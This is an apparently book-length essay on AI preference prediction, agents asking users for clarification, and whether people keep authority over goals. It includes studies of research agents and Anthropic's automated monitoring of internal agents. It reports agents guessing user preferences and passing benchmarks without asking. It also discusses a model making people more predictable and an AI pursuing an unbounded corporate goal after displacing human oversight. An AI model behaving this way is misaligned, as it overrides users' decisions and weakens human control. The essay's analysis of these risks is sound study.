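Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. The 500 questions took each person about two and a half hours, but they brought the twin's answers hardly any closer to the person's own than 14 basic facts did. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins also varied less than the people did. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

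The extra information did help the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their backgrounds predicts 3 for both. Twins might predict 3 and 5, which are still off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. A travel assistant could use a model like this to choose which employees to ask about early flights, even if it could not safely answer for them.

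Other tests have had better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and reached a best correlation of 0.59. One likely reason is that the test questions came from the same survey as the questions given to the model, whereas Peng's participants answered entirely new studies. The paper also cites a study that built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a standard social survey, those twins matched people's answers 83 per cent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later, but a model given only their demographic details scored 74 per cent.

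Personality tests show the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict people's traits from their writing. Many models made predictions close to what is typical of the population, so a low average error was no evidence that they had captured what was particular to each person. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

Stronger models may predict preferences better, but being better at other tasks does not guarantee it. Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite evidence that the training that turns a language model into an assistant makes it worse at predicting how people behave.

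Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, tested something close to the ask-or-guess rule. They built twins of 88 people who answer surveys for pay. A twin answered a question only if the model put at least 75 per cent probability on its answer, and otherwise left the question to the person. The twins answered 51 per cent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Counting their guesses on all the questions, the average error was 1.22, which implies about 1.5 on those they left to the person. So the model's confidence helped it decide when to ask, but even its confident answers were off by about a point. Only 5.7 per cent of the workers fully trusted their twins, and 42 per cent wanted to monitor them.

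### The average person and this one

Suppose 95 of a company's 100 employees accept early flights. An assistant that always books early flights is right 95 per cent of the time without knowing anything about individual employees. But the same five people, perhaps those who take children to school, get the wrong ticket on every trip. They may also be the people whose preferences the model predicts least accurately. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins of people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views were more accurate.

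Predictions about people in general are more useful for ruling out plans than for choosing among good ones. Drexler's approval model can predict that people would object to kidnapping test subjects without distinguishing one person from another. But to predict whether a particular woman would prefer a larger kitchen or a garden, it has to distinguish her from other people, because reasonable people differ on that choice.

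Even the twins' average answer to a question can be wrong. Peng and colleagues calculated that it was about as good a guide to the average human answer as asking ten people at random. The twins also viewed technology more favourably than the people they represented, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. An assistant with this bias might overestimate how much its user wants to leave to it.

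### Whether assistants ask when they should

A system can also take all its direction in advance. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in an office marketplace. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted, what prices they expected and how they liked to negotiate. The agents then bargained without anyone's approval. The total of 186 deals does not show how often someone would have preferred a different deal.

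Agents that are free to ask usually ask too little. *iPrefBench* (2026) gave phone-operating agents tasks with missing details. The agents could infer some of these details from the user's history, but only the user knew the others. The best agent asked for 44.3 per cent of the details that only the user knew. Telling agents to ask more improved their results, but also led to more unnecessary questions.

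Models also often choose their questions badly. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), only GPT-6 Astra (23.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8 per cent) asked for clarification in more than 5 per cent of their attempts at finding information. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 53 per cent were about something the user had already said and 24 per cent about something the user had left out. A simulated user answered the questions, and 9 per cent of its answers conflicted with the task, so the test may understate how much a good question helps.

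An agent that guesses can look as successful as one that asks if a test checks only the final result. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviews 78 runs in which an agent ended up with the right item after an ambiguous request. In 69 runs, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer that established which item the person wanted in only three runs.

Every model tested in *DelegationBench* (2026) chose to ask the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Asking a model whether it would consult its user therefore can't replace observing it during a task.

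Training and better rules can improve this. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether clarification was needed about 84 per cent of the time. The value-of-information method described earlier asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specially for the task, yet it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for that model. It also did about six points better than a system that always asked. Well-chosen questions can therefore both save attention and improve results, but this method still left more than 40 per cent of preferences unsatisfied.

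### Preferences that form and change

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person already knows her reward and that it stays the same. The woman choosing between a kitchen and a garden may not prefer either until she has looked at drawings of both. Her preference may also depend on what else is on offer. For example, people may prefer a £40 hotel to a £60 one until someone adds a £90 hotel, which makes £60 look like a sensible compromise. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins did not reproduce this *compromise effect*.

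The approval-directed design partly addresses this problem because it predicts what she would think after reflection. But she might reach different conclusions if she spent two hours with different drawings. More reflection may not help. Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time could change a person's priorities in surprising ways, and he had more confidence in what someone would say after a few hours at a desk. A system could predict her answer under several different presentations and act only if the answers agreed. If they differed, she would have to spend the time to make the choice herself, however much data the system had about her past.

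Settled preferences can also change. Suppose the travel assistant was 99.5 per cent sure of an employee's preference last month, and there is a 1 per cent chance each month that she changes her mind. It should now be only about 98.5 per cent sure. Guessing would lose about £7.50 on average, so it should ask again. Somebody has to refresh more preferences as the model stores more of them, though the system can often update them from her behaviour.

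Preferences are harder to predict in a new situation, because neither old answers nor recent behaviour may cover it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) successfully predicted how new people would respond to the prices of new products, but its evidence does not extend to other kinds of question. Familiar experiments can also make a model look better than it is. Many people stick with whatever option takes effect if they do nothing. Peng and colleagues' twins did so strongly in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but not in a new experiment. A system could treat unfamiliarity as a reason to ask the person, but it would have to recognise that the situation was unfamiliar.

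### Approval that is accurate but misleading

A model can predict approval perfectly and still support a bad plan. Suppose a hospital manager would approve of moving a clinic to the evening so that people with jobs can attend. If nobody realises that the last bus leaves at six, the model will correctly predict her approval of a plan that leaves patients stranded. Drexler acknowledges that approval models may miss unpredictable, unintended consequences. He expects them to work better on the effects that planners predict, including those of misguided or perverse plans. Other services would have to forecast the effects before the approval model could judge them, so the manager is protected only as far as the forecast is right.

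A system rewarded for accurate predictions might try to make people more predictable. Shah raised this worry about an approval model that was itself a powerful agent, but thought Drexler's kind of model would not try this because it would not search for ways to manipulate people. A model trained once on old records can't change the people who produced them. The risk is greater if developers keep retraining a model on users' responses to its suggestions.

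This can happen even if the system has no plan to influence anyone. If an assistant always books the same hotel, the employee may get used to it and stop considering others. Her bookings then seem to confirm the prediction. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by having people answer each question before they saw the twin's answer. An assistant could do the same for a small random sample of its guesses, though it would have to ask a few extra questions.

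### Reporting an end or supplying one

A preference model that acts without asking replaces the person's decision, even if it predicts that decision correctly. Similarly, if a country cancelled an election and acted on an accurate opinion poll, the party that would have won might still take office, but voters would have lost the chance to change their minds. The person keeps control of her goals only if she can still overrule the model.

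A model can predict a person's preferences without having ends of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot can learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" Its goal should be for her to get what she wants, so the goal is borrowed in the sense used earlier. As long as she did want coffee, the end the model predicted was already hers.

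The case is different if the hospital manager has not made up her mind. Suppose a model correctly predicts that she would approve equally of cutting waiting times in the city first or in the villages first. Her approval can't explain why the system starts in the city. The reason may be a default setting or the order in which a planner listed the options. She has never chosen between city and village patients, so the model's predictions don't reflect such a choice. The system could tell her that she would probably accept either plan and that starting in the city would make village patients wait longer. She might need only a minute to choose, and she would then have set the priority herself.

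## Whether deciding what to pursue remains a human job

The hospital manager who takes a minute to choose between city and village patients sets the priority herself. Licklider expected people to keep setting priorities "at least in the early years". Whether they will do so for longer depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that people are better than machines at choosing goals. The second is that people will keep the authority to choose, whether or not they are better at it. The third is that a person's goals are human by nature, because only that person can decide what they want.

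Deciding what to pursue could remain a human job even where an AI system would do it better. If an AI system picked better priorities for a hospital than any manager could, the health ministry might still leave the decision to a manager, and each patient would still decide what they wanted from the hospital.

### The chief executive who can't improve on the advice

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo argues that the pursuit of efficiency will push people out of AI services. He imagines a firm whose chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system recommends or on how another carries it out, so the firm has no reason to keep her. The separate AI systems then merge into one that both makes and carries out decisions, and somebody may well give it an unbounded goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant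 than other threats.

The argument moves from a claim about choosing means to a conclusion about choosing ends. It treats the chief executive as redundant because her choice of strategy no longer raises profits, but she was also interpreting the goal. Told to maximise shareholder value, she might still refuse to drain a lake that no law protected, or ask the board before closing a town's only factory. Owners who compare profits before and after she leaves won't notice that this judgment is missing.

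When the goal is fixed, as in chess, a human contribution can disappear quickly. In 2005, two amateurs running three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with strong programs, largely because they were good at deciding which program to consult and when. According to Branwen, that skill soon lost its value in such games.

The pattern extends beyond chess. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent.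 Across the experiments, combinations tended to outperform both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating things.

A little arithmetic shows why a person can make good advice worse. Suppose each decision has two options, one of them right, and the adviser recommends the right one with probability *a*. The person rejects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *w* of its right ones. Together they are right with probability

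*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

She improves on the adviser only if (1 − *a*)*c* > *aw*. If the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, she has to be more than four times as likely to reject advice when it is wrong as when it is right. If the adviser is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely, which few people could manage. The formula counts every mistake equally, so she might still be worth her salary if the rare errors she caught were disastrous.

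The formula also works only if each decision has a right answer. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, and a chess move either helps to win or doesn't. The choice between city and village patients has no right answer until somebody decides how much each group's waiting matters. The experiments therefore support Ngo's view that people will become redundant at finding ways to reach goals. They do not test whether people are worse at choosing goals, and it is hard to see how an experiment could without assuming which goals are correct.

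### Who chose the question and who judged the answer

Scientific research is a harder case than chess because researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking. AI companies have begun to measure how much of this work machines direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend from people driving every step of AI development towards a system that designs its own successor. The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

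Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track the trend in public. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that AI "leads". At AL5, AI identifies the problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution.

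Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so close collaboration made up about another two thirds. None had reached AL5.

Work at AL4 begins with a person's prompt, so the rise to 26 per cent shows that people are handing over longer stretches of work, but it is weak evidence of who picks the topics. AL5 is the only one of these levels that includes identifying the problem, and it also requires AI to do everything else. So the index could stay the same even if Claude suggested most of Anthropic's projects and people only approved them before the work began.

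The measurement is also difficult to check. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR then had much better access to the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly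 interpret much of it in several ways.

Two experiments show in more detail what research agents decide. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a model, tried them and studied one another's results. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests.

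For comparison, 28 experienced researchers wrote 30 proposals for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The contest favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and luck typically moved each score by two points, the top score would be about five points too high. Chen and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

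Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so an expert's starting idea seems to add little when the agents can try hundreds of methods and score each one. But every run began with a survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, so people had given all the agents a lot of direction before the experiment started. Without the survey, agents working on flattery did nearly nine points worse, though Chen and colleagues tested this only once. The agents also tended to settle on the approach that dominated the literature, and 98 per cent of their methods against flattery were variations on one idea.

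In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without a scoring program. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, one on how far developers can control the personality a language model displays, the other on detecting when new data differ too much from the data a model was built for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The researchers who wrote those papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as they would for a leading conference.

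The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. Their papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ideas, saw them fail and concluded that no such idea could work. Both finished with more than half their budget unused.

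AI reviewers repeatedly rejected both agents' drafts, often for the faults that human experts later considered most damaging. But the reviews also included many minor complaints. The agents had goals and information but lacked a sense of which problems mattered most. They gave all the complaints similar weight and added caveats when they should have started again.

| Study | Who chose the question | Who chose the approach | Who judged the result |
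|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, for work that Claude "leads" | A person, in a high-level prompt | Mostly Claude | A human supervisor; Claude models rated how automated the work was |
| Chen and colleagues | The researchers, who picked the problems and the tests | The agents | A scoring program, with AI judges for some tests |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors | The agents | The same authors |

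People chose the question in every case. The agents did well when somebody had already turned the question into a score, and badly when they had to work out what would count as an answer. This suggests that in the summer of 2026 people were still better at part of choosing aims, though two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with another company's model had similar faults, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to try again with newer models.

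This advantage may not last. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 11 collaborators what they expected. Nine thought the agents would get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did not. Chen and colleagues already suggest training a model to forecast which kinds of bad behaviour will appear in future systems, so that developers know what to test for first. That would automate part of what the researchers did when they picked the ten problems for their own study.

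### Keeping the authority to choose

Drexler predicts that senior decision-makers will keep their authority, assuming they lack high confidence that AI systems will consistently choose as people would wish. The prediction does not depend on people being better than AI systems at choosing. Drexler makes an exception for decision-makers who are "forcibly dislodged", perhaps because more powerful people have lost trust in them.

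That exception covers Ngo's chief executive. She would like to keep her job, but the board can dismiss her, and the shareholders can replace the board. Drexler's argument applies fully only to people with nobody above them. However, the law may require a company's directors to be human, as it does in Delaware, the American state where many large companies are registered. A Delaware company could therefore run with no human employees and still need a human board. If that board met for eight days a year, it would have to fit into those days all the directing the chief executive used to do over the whole year.

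Drexler's condition about confidence also weakens his argument over time. As an AI system keeps choosing well, people become more confident in it and have less reason to make the next decision themselves. Their confidence may not be justified. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident in their answers after using AI, even when it had misled them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no one takes it from them and no AI system seeks power. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes can reinforce one another, as when a company that no longer employs many people uses its wealth to influence the laws that govern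 it.

A finance minister whose country raised most of its revenue from data centres and little from wages would still sign the budget, as Drexler predicts. But if the data centres' owners threatened to move abroad, she would have to avoid offending them, while she could still risk offending commuters. Even if her advisers described every option honestly, all her realistic options might favour the owners. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with how much her decision can still achieve, whereas Drexler's argument is about who makes it.

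There are good objections to the argument that people will lose influence if they stop being economically useful. Children and pensioners produce little, yet many countries spend heavily on both because voters want it. People would not automatically lose their votes or property when they stopped being useful. They could also use AI advisers of the kind Drexler describes to notice that they were losing influence and plan a response.

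But children and pensioners have relatives who work and pay taxes, and a population that nobody depended on would have no such protectors. Good advice would help less if everyone saw the problem but acting first would put anyone at a disadvantage. A finance minister might understand the problem and still need 20 other governments to tax data centres at the same rate. AI services could help negotiate such an agreement, but each government would have to want it while it still had the power to enforce it. How far people lose control in this way seems to depend mostly on whether they protect their position early, and neither Drexler nor Kulveit and colleagues can establish in advance whether they will.

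### Laws that require a person to decide

Governments can protect human authority by requiring that a person make certain decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies the same idea.

Such laws guarantee what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but real authority may still lie elsewhere. A manager who has to confirm 60 dismissals in an hour has one minute for each. She can meet a bare requirement for a human decision without learning anything about the people she dismisses. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in 2023, when it ruled in a case about a German credit agency that producing a credit score automatically can itself count as an automated decision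 if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't satisfy the rule just by having a clerk pass on the computer's answer. Legislators could go further and require the person who confirms a decision to record what she examined and why she agreed.

Humans can end up doing very little of the oversight of AI agents, as Anthropic's own figures show. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checked records of completed work and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. Business Today reports that this system flags one or two records in every thousand, so people see roughly one in a million or fewer. This arrangement may catch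 dangerous behaviour well, but it would not reveal whether thousands of agents were doing harmless work that nobody at the company would have chosen.

Requiring human decisions also creates delays, and people who want faster results will try to shorten them. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark describes the channels for new drug candidates as "very, very narrow pipes" and asks how to broaden them before AI produces many more candidates. Some of the delay comes from trials, which take time whatever anyone decides, and some comes from officials reading applications. The officials could get through more applications by reading each one less closely, so a law that requires human decisions but provides no extra people to make them protects less as the number of decisions grows.

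### What only the person can settle

The third claim, that a person's goals are human by nature, has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that a person knows better than anyone else what she wants. This is often false, because many preferences form only when she sees the options, and a model or a close friend may predict her choice before she makes it.

On the strong reading, a person makes something her goal by settling on it, so even a perfect forecast of her choice can't replace the choice itself, just as an opinion poll can't replace an election.

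The strong reading is right, but it gives people little protection. Because it defines what counts as someone's own end, no advance in AI could refute it, but it also doesn't predict what anyone will do. A hospital could run for years on priorities that nobody had chosen, even though those priorities would not be the patients' ends.

Many of a person's goals are *intermediate goals*, which, like a system's subgoals, only serve some *final end*. A father who wants his daughter to recover from an illness also wants a blood test, a laboratory to analyse it and a courier to take it there. He can leave all of these to a machine and lose nothing. The choice of hospital is different, because one hospital may have slightly better results while another is close enough for him to visit every evening, which he also cares about. A person can delegate an intermediate goal without loss only if the choice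 between ways of reaching it doesn't affect their other ends, or if the system knows how they would balance those ends.

By this standard, "maximise shareholder value" is an intermediate goal, because few people want a high share price for its own sake. A shareholder may want a secure retirement, clean air, a job for her son and a factory in her town. A human chief executive could take some of this into account because she would share many of these concerns. The system in Ngo's example would pursue the intermediate goal as if it were final. The danger would then come more from people giving the system an intermediate goal than from the system choosing its own goals.

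The tests in Chen and colleagues' study were also stand-ins for something else, and the researchers chose carefully how to combine them. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its results, found by multiplying the results together and taking a root. Suppose one method closes 60 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour on each of three tests, while another closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent. The second has the higher ordinary average, 63 against 60, but the first has the higher geometric mean, 60 against 43. The researchers had decided that a large gain on one test should not make up for failure on another, which is a judgement about what matters, and the agents worked under it throughout. When the agents had only one test to improve, their methods did not carry over to others.

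If people kept only their final ends, such as health and fairness, and delegated everything else, they would need very little time to state them. But nearly any plan for a hospital is compatible with both ends, whether it starts in the city or in the villages. Most of what affected patients would depend on how the system balanced one end against another, and conflicts between ends come up in the details, long after people have stated them. To keep control, people would also have to balance the ends themselves, at least where the stakes were high.

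The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic has sketched in which people still set the direction while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. If all 100 people spent a 40-hour week only directing, each would have about 24 minutes for every week of work that a person would once have done in the first case, and 2.4 minutes in the second. This could be enough if choices that involve people's goals were rare and the system brought them to the right person. Anthropic faces one such choice when it decides how much of its computing power for AI research and development to spend on safety work. In one week of July 2026, the share was about 6 per cent. Claude might be able to predict what each possible share would achieve, but how much progress to give up for how much safety depends on what the people affected want.

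Some goals can't be delegated, because the person wants to do the thing herself. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human player for many years, but people still play chess and watch others play. A scientist may want to choose her own question for the same reason, even if an AI system would have chosen a more fruitful one.
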